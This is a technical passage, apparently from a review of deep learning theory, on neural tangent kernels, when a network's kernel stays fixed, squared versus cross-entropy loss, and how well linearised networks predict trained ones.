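$$\bigl\lVert U_Q(T) - U_Q(s) - A\,(U_S(T) - U_S(s))\bigr\rVert \le \lVert R_\perp\rVert\,\sqrt{L(s) - L(T)}.$$

The norm of $R_\perp$ is the largest value of $\lVert Gh\rVert/\sqrt{h^\top W h}$ among nonzero patterns h with Dh = 0. In the three-stage example, these patterns are the multiples of (1, 0). The pattern (1, 0) moves the test prediction by 0.5 and has $h^\top W h = 0.625$, so the norm is 0.63. Litman and Guo also prove that no nonlinear function of the training displacement has a smaller worst-case error.

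They show that the remainder is zero exactly when G sends to zero every pattern that D sends to zero, so it is zero whenever D is invertible, for any loss. If $K_{SS}$ is invertible, squared loss guarantees an exact operator, and a run trained with cross-entropy will usually have one too, because square matrices are typically invertible.

For losses other than the squared loss, an operator with zero remainder can still be unusable in practice, because D can be nearly singular. If the third stage of the example lasts 0.9 time units instead of 1, D is invertible and the exact operator is (10, −9). If it lasts 1.1 units, the exact operator is (−10, 11). These entries are large even though the test prediction follows a single training prediction at every moment. An error of 0.01 in one training displacement would change the predicted test displacement by about 0.1. The operator's size therefore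 needs checking as well as the remainder.

Litman and Guo also bound the remainder without computing D or G, by assuming that the network's predictions are smooth functions of the input. The idea is that a round trip on the training set produces a change in the network's function that is zero at every training point. A smooth function that is zero at closely spaced points cannot get large between them. Suppose that the data lie on a surface of dimension d, and that the network has m continuous derivatives with respect to the input, where m > d/2. Then

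$$\lVert R_\perp\rVert \le C\,\sqrt{|Q|}\;h_S^{\,m - d/2}\;\Lambda_m.$$

The fill distance $h_S$ is the largest distance from a point on the surface to its nearest training point, and |Q| is the number of test points. C depends on the surface, the smoothness m and the number of outputs. $\Lambda_m$ measures how strongly and how unevenly parameter changes affect the function over the run. The kernel can change by any amount.

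The fill distance of n well-spread points shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so the bound shrinks like $n^{-(m/d - 1/2)}$. For d = 2 and m = 3, ten times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller. For d = 20 and m = 11, it reduces the bound by only 11 per cent. Litman and Guo acknowledge that the bound is useful only when m is much larger than d, and therefore mostly for low-dimensional data. Increasing m also adds higher derivatives to $\Lambda_m$, which can then be very large.

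They do not report measuring the remainder of a network trained with cross-entropy, so it is unknown whether it matters in practice.

### Does the squared loss work for classification?

The theorem would matter more if people could train classifiers with the squared loss without losing much accuracy. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, except the learning rate, and averaged five runs per task. The squared loss was at least as accurate on 22 of the 28 tasks.

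| Model and task | Measure | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 (film reviews) | accuracy, % | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| LSTM+CNN, MRPC (paraphrases) | accuracy, % | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Transformer-XL, enwik8 (text prediction) | accuracy, % | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| VGG+BLSTM, Librispeech (speech) | word error rate, % | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (images) | accuracy, % | 76.2 | 76.1 |
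| EfficientNet, ImageNet (images) | accuracy, % | 74.6 | 77.0 |

Many of the differences are small. Cross-entropy had its clearest advantage with EfficientNet, but Hui and Belkin warn against concluding that it is better for vision in general. Their largest tasks had 1,000 classes, far fewer than the number of tokens in a modern language model's vocabulary, so the results do not show which loss is better for such models.

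They removed the final softmax layer and applied the squared loss to the raw scores, which is the case the theorem covers. For most tasks with 42 or more classes, they raised the target for the correct class from 1 to 15 or 30, and for the tasks with 1,000 classes they gave the correct class's error 15 times the weight. These changes keep the curvature constant, so the theorem still applies.

Keeping the softmax would make the loss non-quadratic in the scores. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds that, in this version, the learning speed has an extra factor proportional to p(1 − p) compared with cross-entropy. Learning is therefore slow when the model gives the correct class a very low probability, which fits Hui and Belkin's observation that the softmax layer seemed to impede optimization.

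*Fit without fear* (2021) also argues for the squared loss on theoretical grounds, noting that cross-entropy leads away from solutions that fit the labels exactly, which makes training harder to analyse. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) adds a squared penalty on the scores of the wrong classes to cross-entropy, and reports better accuracy and calibration than cross-entropy alone on most of its tasks. The curvature of this combined loss still changes, so the theorem does not cover it.

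*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports more recent experiments in which cross-entropy clearly beats the squared loss under the standard scaling of weights and learning rates, but not under μP, a scaling designed to keep very wide networks learning features. The paper proposes that this is because, under the standard scaling, cross-entropy remains stable at much larger learning rates, which let the kernel of a wide network change.

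*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models to forecast events, with rewards based on either the squared error or the logarithm of the forecast probability. On 965 held-out questions, the model trained on squared error had the lowest squared error, and the model trained on the logarithm had the best logarithmic score and calibration. The runs used different amounts of computation, and a squared error in a probability is again not quadratic in the model's scores. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the coupling theorem, but it shows that the choice of loss affects which kind of accuracy a model achieves.

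The choice of loss also affects how easy an operator is to compute. *Sven* (2026), which introduces an optimizer based on the singular values of a Jacobian, tracked those values while training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At the start, they looked similar under cross-entropy and squared loss. A few then came to dominate under cross-entropy, while they stayed more even under squared loss. The best-performing setting discarded many of the small singular values under cross-entropy and none under squared loss. If $J_S$ behaves in the same way, $K_{SS}$ has more tiny eigenvalues after training with cross-entropy, and any operator that uses its pseudoinverse will depend more on which eigenvalues one treats as zero.

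## When does a neural network's kernel stay fixed?

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that a model's tangent kernel is the same at every parameter setting if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. A neural network is not linear in its parameters, so its kernel can at best be nearly constant over the region that training visits. When the kernel isn't nearly constant, squared loss still guarantees that Litman and Guo's window operator exists, but the operator holds only for the run that produced it.

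The Hessian of the prediction, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters, limits how much the kernel can change. If the norm of this matrix is at most ε everywhere within a distance R of the starting parameters, then a sensitivity vector can change by at most εR while the parameters stay in that region. Each kernel entry is the dot product of two such vectors, so it changes by at most an amount of order εR.

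For the operator $A$ to stay nearly fixed, the kernel change must also be small compared with the smallest eigenvalue of $K_{SS}$. If the two kernel blocks change by small amounts $\Delta_{SS}$ and $\Delta_{QS}$, the operator changes by approximately $(\Delta_{QS} - A\,\Delta_{SS})K_{SS}^{-1}$. In the earlier straight-line model with training inputs 1 and 1.1, $K_{SS}$ had eigenvalues 4.21 and 0.0024. A kernel change of 0.001 is negligible next to the first but is 42 per cent of the second.

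### Many small changes in a wide layer

In the parametrisation of Jacot and colleagues, all weights start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. Liu and colleagues explain the effect with one hidden layer of m neurons, a smooth nonlinearity σ and output weights $v_i$ that stay fixed at 1 or −1:

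$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

The sensitivity of the prediction to $w_i$ is $v_i\,\sigma'(w_i x)\,x/\sqrt m$. The kernel is a sum of $m$ products of such terms, each product of order $1/m$, so its size doesn't depend on the width. The second derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $v_i\,\sigma''(w_i x)\,x^2/\sqrt m$. The mixed second derivatives are zero because each weight affects only its own neuron, so the Hessian is diagonal. Its norm is therefore its largest entry in absolute value, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

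In a network with $m$ neurons, training moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.01, so no neuron changes much. The parameter vector still moves a distance of about 1, and the 10,000 small effects on the output add up to a change of order 1.

Jacot and colleagues prove that, as all hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialisation converges in probability to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters. They also prove that the kernel stays at that limit during training, over any time span in which the accumulated size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs remains bounded. The squared loss meets this condition because its residual never grows. The second result assumes a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, although they think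 this smoothness is not strictly needed.

Lee and colleagues bound how much the kernel of a finite network changes during training. They assume the squared loss, hidden layers of equal width $m$, and a limiting kernel whose smallest eigenvalue on the training set, $\lambda_{\min}$, is positive. The learning rate must be below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Then, with probability close to 1, the kernel changes by at most order $1/\sqrt m$, however long training lasts. The network's predictions also stay within order $1/\sqrt m$ of those of its linearised version.

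They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and measured a change smaller than this bound and closer to 1/m. A possible explanation comes from the one-layer network above, where each weight moves in a direction that depends on the random sign $v_i$, so the resulting changes to the kernel mostly cancel.

The initial kernel of a network of width $m$ differs from the infinite-width kernel by order $1/\sqrt m$, which is more than the kernel changes during training. A fixed operator built from the network's own initial kernel is therefore better than one built from the infinite-width kernel.

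### Wide networks whose kernels still change

Liu and colleagues extend the Hessian argument to deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, with smooth nonlinearities, a linear output layer and Gaussian initialisation. If the narrowest hidden layer has width $m$, then with high probability the Hessian's norm is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, throughout any ball of fixed radius around the starting parameters. This bound doesn't depend on how the network is trained, so it applies to any loss and any optimizer that keeps the parameters inside the ball.

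If the output layer is nonlinear, the kernel changes during training however wide the network is. If the model's output is φ(f), where f is a wide network with a linear output, then each diagonal entry of the model's kernel is $\varphi'(f)^2$ times the corresponding entry for f. When φ is the sigmoid, which converts a score into a probability, φ′ falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, so the kernel entry drops to 13 per cent of its starting value.

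Liu and colleagues tested whether small parameter changes are enough to keep the kernel constant. They compared a network with a linear output to a softmax version with the same parameters throughout training. They varied the width from 30 to a million neurons and trained on 60 synthetic data points. As the width grew, the kernel of the linear-output network became constant, while that of the softmax version kept changing substantially. Since the parameters were identical, small parameter changes alone cannot explain a constant kernel.

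For train-test coupling, this failure is easy to avoid by following the raw scores, as before, instead of the probabilities.

There is no such remedy for a narrow layer inside the network. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian's norm stays above a positive constant, with a probability they can make close to 1, in one network with two arbitrarily wide layers and a single-neuron layer between them. The early layers can affect the output only by noticeably changing that neuron's value, which changes the input to the later layers. In an experiment with wide layers of 10,000 neurons and a narrow layer of 3 to 1,000, the kernel change shrank roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

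Training can succeed even when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the squared loss converges exponentially fast for a wide network with a nonlinear output function φ, provided that φ′ stays bounded away from zero.

### Output scale matters even without width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that a fixed kernel results from scaling rather than from having many parameters. Let h(w) be the model's predictions, y the targets, Dh the first derivative with respect to the parameters and D²h the second. To cover the distance to the targets, the parameters must move about $\lVert h(w_0)-y\rVert/\lVert Dh\rVert$. Over that distance the first derivative changes by about $\lVert D^2h\rVert$ times as much. Dividing by the size of the first derivative gives its relative change,

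$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0) - y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0)\rVert^2}.$$

When κ is far below 1, the model can fit its targets before its derivative changes much. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The network f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) shows the effect with a single neuron. As before, the training input is (1, 0), the test input is (1, 1), and w starts at (0, 1). The training prediction aw₁ has a second derivative of norm 1 and a first derivative of norm a, so κ is the label's size divided by a².

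| Start | κ | $K_{SS}$, start to end | Operator, label 1.414 | Operator, label −1.414 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1.414 | 1 to 3 | 1.293 | 0.707 |
| a = 1, output multiplied by 10 | 0.141 | 100 to 103.9 | 1.069 | 0.931 |
| a = 10 | 0.014 | 100 to 100.04 | 1.0007 | 0.9993 |

When a starts at 10, w₁ has to rise only to 0.141 to produce the required training prediction, and this raises a by 0.001. The operator's distance from 1 shrinks roughly as 1/a³ for large a. The strong dependence on the label at a = 1 has almost vanished.

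Another drawback of the larger scale is that the test prediction starts at 10 instead of 1. Training does not remove that 10, so the final prediction is 11.415. Chizat and colleagues therefore assume that the model's initial output is zero, which one can arrange by subtracting the initial function.

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" compares a model multiplied by a factor α with its linearised version. If the starting output is zero, their predictions differ by at most order 1/α over any fixed time span, for any loss with a Lipschitz gradient, such as cross-entropy. The constant in this bound can grow exponentially with the time span, but for the squared loss it grows only quadratically. A bound for unlimited time requires a strongly convex loss, such as the squared loss, and a model that can fit any small change in its training predictions.

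The criterion also shows when increasing the width leads to a fixed kernel. For a sum of m independent neurons multiplied by α(m), whose expected output at initialization is zero, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a constant times $m^{-1/2} + 1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt m$, the expected κ goes to zero as the width grows. With the mean-field scaling $\alpha = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee a fixed kernel. Under this scaling, the neurons keep moving noticeably at any width.

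Liu and colleagues object that Jacot and colleagues' networks don't involve rescaling, since their outputs start at order 1 and their labels aren't rescaled. In those networks, the ratio of the second derivative to the squared first derivative becomes small. The disagreement is partly about the name "lazy training", since both sides use the same κ, and Chizat and colleagues' own analysis of two-layer networks doesn't rely on rescaling the output either. But Liu and colleagues are right that a small movement of each parameter isn't enough to explain why the kernel stays fixed.

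### Parametrisations that keep learning features

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies the infinite-width limits of fully connected networks whose weights, starting variance and learning rate are scaled by powers of the width $m$. For every choice of powers, a single exponent $r$ computed from them determines the kind of limit. During training, the activations of the last hidden layer change by order $m^{-r}$.

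| Parametrisation | Size of starting output weights | Learning rate | r | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1/\sqrt m$ | shrinks as 1/m | 1/2 | fixed kernel |
| Neural tangent | $1/\sqrt m$ | constant | 1/2 | fixed kernel |
| Maximal update (μP) | 1/m | constant | 0 | feature learning |

In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, the gradient that reaches each neuron is proportional to its output weight. Under the neural-tangent parametrisation, the output weights are about $1/\sqrt m$, so each neuron's activation also changes by about $1/\sqrt m$. Multiplying these changes by the output weights and adding them over the $m$ neurons gives an output change of order 1. Under μP the output weights are about $1/m$, but the updates to the hidden weights are $\sqrt m$ times larger than under the neural-tangent parametrisation. Each activation therefore changes by order 1, and the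 output again changes by order 1. Both networks learn at a similar speed, but only the μP network changes its features.

Yang and Hu proved that if a parametrisation neither blows up nor leaves the network's function unchanged, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity, a loss with a continuous derivative, stochastic gradient descent and a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. Some condition on the nonlinearity is necessary, because a linear one-hidden-layer network has a fixed kernel when only its first layer trains, even though its features change.

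The theorem implies that width alone does not determine whether the kernel stays fixed. It also implies that an infinitely wide feature-learning network must output zero for every input at initialization, so its test predictions contain no contribution from a random initial function.

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the fixed-kernel theory as elegant but limited, because a kernel that doesn't evolve cannot capture feature learning. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives similar conditions in a minimal model whose output is quadratic in the weights. The model's tangent kernel depends on the weights only through two summary statistics, and under gradient flow it changes at a rate of order 1 for certain values of the scaling exponents.

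### Depth and finite-width corrections

At finite width, we can write down exactly what makes the kernel change. Under the squared loss and gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}K(x,x') = \sum_i O_3(x,x',x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $O_3$ measures how fast the kernel entry changes when the parameters move along the sensitivity vector of training example i. $O_3$ changes in turn through a fourth-order quantity, and so on without end. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) sets out this hierarchy and asks how many of its equations one must keep for a solution accurate to order 1/m.

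The size of the corrections depends on depth as well as width. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study fully connected ReLU networks at initialisation. The average of a diagonal kernel entry K(x, x) doesn't depend on the width at all. Its spread does, because the average of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the average of K(x, x) is, up to constant factors,

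$$\exp\!\left(5\,\frac{\text{depth}}{\text{width}}\right).$$

If the depth stays fixed while the width grows, the exponent goes to zero, consistent with Jacot and colleagues' limit. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel remains random however large the network becomes.

Hanin and Nica also prove that after one training step with the squared loss on a single input x, the average relative change of K(x, x) is, up to constant factors and the learning rate, the same exponential times depth²/(width × input dimension). For an input of 784 pixels, this product is about 0.00013 with 10 layers of width 1,000 and about 0.78 with 100 layers of width 200.

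These theorems cover only one diagonal entry of the kernel and only the first step of training. Hanin and Nica say it is unclear whether the conclusion extends to larger batches or to pairs of different inputs. The operator depends on those pairs, and a growth factor shared by all kernel entries would cancel from it. The theorems therefore show that a deep network's kernel changes, but leave open whether the operator does. Very deep networks of this type are also hard to train, since gradient descent is numerically unstable unless the ratio of depth to width is fairly small.

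Later work computes the corrections for pairs of inputs. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) compares a trained network's infinite-width prediction with its finite-width corrections and works out how the corrections depend on depth and the widths of the hidden layers. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) uses diagrams from particle physics to organise the algebra. Its equations give the first-order corrections to the kernel's statistics for any inputs, and also cover the higher derivatives needed to predict training to leading order. The corrections to the kernel's statistics agree with randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU, the kernel's diagonal entries need no correction, which fits Hanin and Nica's exact average.

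### Large learning rates

A wide network stops behaving like a fixed-kernel model above a critical learning rate. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), this rate is $2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ measures the curvature of the loss at the start of training. Above this rate, a linear model diverges, but a wide network can still converge by moving to a region of lower curvature.

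A linear network with one hidden layer shows how. Let the prediction for the only training example be $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt m$, with label 0 and squared loss. The kernel is the single number $\lambda = (\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2)/m$. Working out one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$f_{t+1} = \Bigl(1 - \eta\lambda_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{m}\Bigr)f_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}\,(4 - \eta\lambda_t).$$

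If ηλ is below 2, the prediction shrinks from the start and λ changes by only about 1/m. If ηλ is between 2 and 4, the prediction first grows in size while alternating in sign. Once its size reaches about $\sqrt m$, the update in the second equation lowers λ by an amount that doesn't vanish with width.

For example, let m = 100, η = 1, f = 1 and λ = 3. In four steps the prediction grows to 9.1 in size and the loss rises from 0.5 to 41. In the next step λ falls from 2.2 to 0.71. The prediction then converges to 0 and λ settles at about 0.18, so the kernel has lost 94 per cent of its initial size.

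This behavior is called the catapult effect after *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020), which analyses a solvable model in a limit where width and training time both grow. In that limit, sharp boundaries separate the lazy, catapult and divergent phases. For deep ReLU networks the evidence is experimental, and the paper conjectures that the largest usable learning rate is about $12/\lambda_0$. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds that, for classification with the logistic and exponential losses, the effect depends on whether the data are separable. It leaves nonlinear networks as an open question.

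The catapult effect is consistent with Yang and Hu's dichotomy because the prediction takes about log m steps to grow to $\sqrt m$, while their theorem covers only a number of steps that doesn't depend on the width.

In the linear network above, the catapult doesn't change the operator, because the prediction for any other input is a fixed multiple of the training prediction. In a general network, the catapult can change the operator, because the kernel entries need not all shrink by the same factor.

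### Long training under cross-entropy

Under the squared loss, the residuals of a wide network shrink exponentially, so their integral over training time, which drives the change in the kernel, stays finite even if training never stops. Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite predictions. Its output gradient shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, so the corresponding integral grows without limit.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that this prevents the kernel from staying fixed forever. They consider binary classification with fully connected ReLU networks and simplified residual networks trained by gradient flow. At any finite width, the distance between the kernel on the training points and its infinite-width limit eventually exceeds a positive constant independent of width.

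The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, which is strictly positive definite, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue would stay above a positive constant. Yu and colleagues show that the parameters would then grow without bound, which cannot happen if the kernel stays close to its limit.

They conclude that tangent-kernel theory is not applicable in this setting, but this is too strong for training that stops. The single-neuron network again shows how long the kernel can take to change. Suppose we train it with the logistic loss on the input (1, 0) with a positive label, and let p be the training prediction. Its kernel is $\sqrt{a_0^4 + 4p^2}$, where $a_0$ is the starting value of a, so it grows without limit as training continues, for every $a_0$. Starting at a = 1, the kernel doubles after about 1.6 time units. Starting at a = 10, it doubles only when p reaches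 87, after about $10^{35}$ time units, and even then the operator is only 1.026.

The order of the limits in width and training time therefore matters. Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers the logistic loss for any fixed training time, because each output gradient is at most 1 in size and so its integral over that time is bounded. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work that also fixes the training time and lets the width grow, but their own theorem fixes the width and lets the time grow. A penalty on the distance from the starting parameters, like the one Plenk and colleagues add to cross-entropy, gives the loss a minimum at finite predictions, which removes the reason for the predictions to keep growing.

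### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls all parameters toward zero, so it can change the kernel even in an infinitely wide network. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, consider networks in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by $c^k$. A ReLU network with k layers and no biases has this property. With decay rate β, their infinite-width equations are

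$$K(t) = e^{-2(k-1)\beta t}\,K(0), \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = -K(t)\,g - k\beta\,U,$$

where U stands for the predictions on any inputs and K(t) pairs those inputs with the training points. With three layers and β = 0.001, the kernel halves every 173 time units. Under the squared loss, all predictions eventually decay to zero as well.

This theorem assumes gradient flow, the neural-tangent parametrisation and a conjecture by Dyer and Gur-Ari about how certain averages scale with width. Other work has proved the conjecture for polynomial nonlinearities, but the evidence for common nonlinearities is experimental.

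The kernel is far from constant here, but every entry shrinks by the same factor, so $A = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}$ keeps its initial value. Subtracting A times the equation for the training predictions from the equation for the test predictions removes the output gradient, which leaves

$$U_Q(t) = A\,U_S(t) + e^{-k\beta t}\,\bigl(U_Q(0) - A\,U_S(0)\bigr).$$

For k = 1, this is the earlier result for linear models with weight decay. The operator remains fixed, and what remains of the initial function decays faster in deeper networks.

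*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives a neural-tangent limit for training in discrete steps with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. After s steps with decay λ, the covariance of each layer after the first includes a factor of $(1-\lambda)^{2s}$.

Penalizing the distance from the starting parameters keeps the kernel from collapsing. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) calls this penalty the canonical choice for the kernel regime, because in that regime it equals the squared kernel norm of the change in the network's function. That equality fails once the network learns features, so the argument no longer applies.

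Weight decay also affects feature-learning networks differently. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds that, with weight decay, infinitely wide networks in the feature-learning limit settle at a non-zero kernel and a non-zero predictor. The final kernel aligns more closely with the training targets as feature learning gets stronger. It therefore depends on the labels, so we cannot expect an operator computed before training to remain valid.

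## How well does a fixed kernel predict trained networks?

A network's initial kernel predicts its individual test outputs well if the network is very wide and trains with small learning rates. For ordinary image networks, regression with the initial kernel is usually less accurate than the network itself, while regression with the kernel from the end of training is about as accurate. But similar accuracy does not imply similar predictions, and few experiments have compared the predictions themselves.

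Kernel regression predicts $A\,y$ for the test points, where $A$ is calculated from the kernel at a single moment. This assumes that the same operator applied throughout training and that the network's starting function was zero. The second assumption can matter as much as the first. In the earlier network f(x) = a(w·x), starting from a = 1 with the label 1.414, training moves the test prediction from 1 to 2.828. Regression gives 1.414 with the initial kernel and 1.886 with the final kernel. Adding the starting prediction of 1 raises these to 2.414 and 2.886, so the final kernel's prediction is then close to the trained network's.

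### Output by output in wide networks

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons to tell horses from planes, using 256 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. They also calculated the network's outputs at each time from its initial kernel alone. These predictions closely matched the real outputs on both training and test images, and were more accurate than predictions from the infinite-width kernel.

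They then trained a residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using the squared loss, small batches and momentum. A linearised copy trained the same way again closely matched its outputs and accuracy.

These experiments used learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow. The linearisation error shrank with network width and grew with dataset size. When Lee and colleagues trained on 50,000 MNIST digits with cross-entropy, the error could become much larger late in training, because any earlier difference between the network and its linearisation grows along with the scores.

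### Accuracy on images

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the exact infinite-width kernel of convolutional networks. They compared regression using this kernel with 1,024-channel networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. Neither method used data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Pooling means averaging each channel over the whole image before the last layer.

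| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The kernels did better than the shallow networks and worse than the deep ones, although the three-layer network without pooling did not fit its training set. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits. The output scale may have contributed too. They multiplied the networks' outputs by 0.05 to start them near zero, which makes Chizat and colleagues' κ roughly twenty times larger and moves a finite network away from the fixed-kernel regime.

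With little data, a fixed kernel can be more accurate than a modern trained network. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared a 14-layer convolutional kernel with ResNet-34, a standard residual network, on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel reached 36.57 per cent test accuracy and the network 33.15 per cent. With 640 images the kernel was about one point more accurate, and with 1,280 the network could be more accurate.

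A comparison at one dataset size can therefore mislead. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead measured how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. They fitted a power law, $n^{-\beta}$, to the error. They trained a small convolutional network with the squared loss to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images, and used the same optimizer settings for the network and its kernels.

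| Model | β | Error after ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 49% of the previous error |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 61% |
| Network's initial kernel | 0.185 | 65% |

Because the exponents differ, the network's advantage keeps growing with more data, at least over the range tested. The network kept the larger exponent with a width of 16 or 1,024 channels instead of 64, with the learning rate tripled or cut to a tenth, or without momentum, minibatches or early stopping.

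Since the network and the kernel must agree at infinite width, the network has to get worse at some point as it widens. Vyas and colleagues observed this on a task with 1,000 images of digits, where they could train networks with up to 4,096 channels. Accuracy first rose with width, then fell toward that of the infinite-width kernel. So a network that closely matches its linearised copy, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, does not necessarily perform well.

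### When linearised networks mislead

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found tasks on which the tangent kernel outperforms the network by a wide margin. The claim in a 2026 forum post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, that small networks outperform their tangent kernels is therefore too general. The post also says that the fixed-kernel limit is "definitely not how neural networks learn".

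One experiment used CIFAR-10 images with new labels. Each task took one eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel (an eigenvector extended to all inputs) and labelled each image by the eigenfunction's sign on that image. By construction, the tasks get harder for the linearised network as the eigenvalue falls. They were harder for the real networks in the same order, and the harder tasks took more training steps and moved the parameters further. But the linearised networks were much more accurate than the real ones.

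In a second set of tasks, a single direction in the input separated the two classes, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the initial kernel to predict which directions a convolutional network would find easy. They based the prediction on the alignment between a labelling f and the kernel, which is the average of f(x)K(x,x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. The predicted order of difficulty was again right, but this time the real networks were much more accurate than their linearised copies.

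The initial kernel can rank tasks by difficulty for a given network without predicting the network's accuracy, or even whether it will beat the kernel. When separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the rest, some networks did much better than their linearised copies, but mostly with larger training sets. With fewer examples, the parameters stayed closer to their starting values, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

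### How quickly the kernel improves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, asked how much ordinary training a network needs before the rest can be done with a fixed kernel. They trained ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the training set), then linearised it at its current parameters and trained only the linearised model.

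- If they linearised after three or four epochs, the test error was at least three times lower than if they linearised at the start.
- If they linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, it matched that of a network trained normally for 200.

These figures slightly overstate the kernel's performance, because Fort and colleagues stopped the linearised training at the point of lowest test error. The linearised model also starts from the partly trained network's function, so the comparison tests a fixed operator only over the window from epoch 30 to the end of the run.

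They also tracked the kernel, using one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices. Scaling the whole kernel does not affect this distance, and the scale would cancel from the operator anyway. The kernel's direction changed quickly in the first few epochs, then kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even with a constant learning rate. Large learning rates do not fully explain the early change, because ordinary training at a very low learning rate still gave lower errors than linearised training in the first few epochs.

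Vyas and colleagues disputed the idea that the kernel learns quickly and then settles. They extracted the kernel at many times during training, fitted each version to the whole training set, and measured its test error. For about the first 140 batches (half an epoch), the kernel hardly improved and the network behaved like its initial kernel. The error then fell along a roughly straight line on log-log axes until the network had nearly fitted its training data, after 32 epochs.

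The two findings are compatible, as Vyas and colleagues note. Suppose the error halves whenever the training time quadruples, so that it is 40% after 1 epoch, 20% after 4, 10% after 16 and 5% after 64. This looks like a sudden drop followed by a plateau on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes. In both findings the kernel keeps changing, so using a fixed operator for the later part of training is an approximation, and its error depends on when that part begins.

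### The kernel at the end of training

Vyas and colleagues tested only the final kernel, often called the after-kernel, because a full linearisation around the final parameters includes the trained network's function and so matches the network before any fitting. When they trained a network on n examples and fitted its after-kernel to the same examples, the accuracy was very close to the network's. Fitting it to n fresh examples gave similar results, so the after-kernel's success does not depend on being learned from the same labels it is fitted to.

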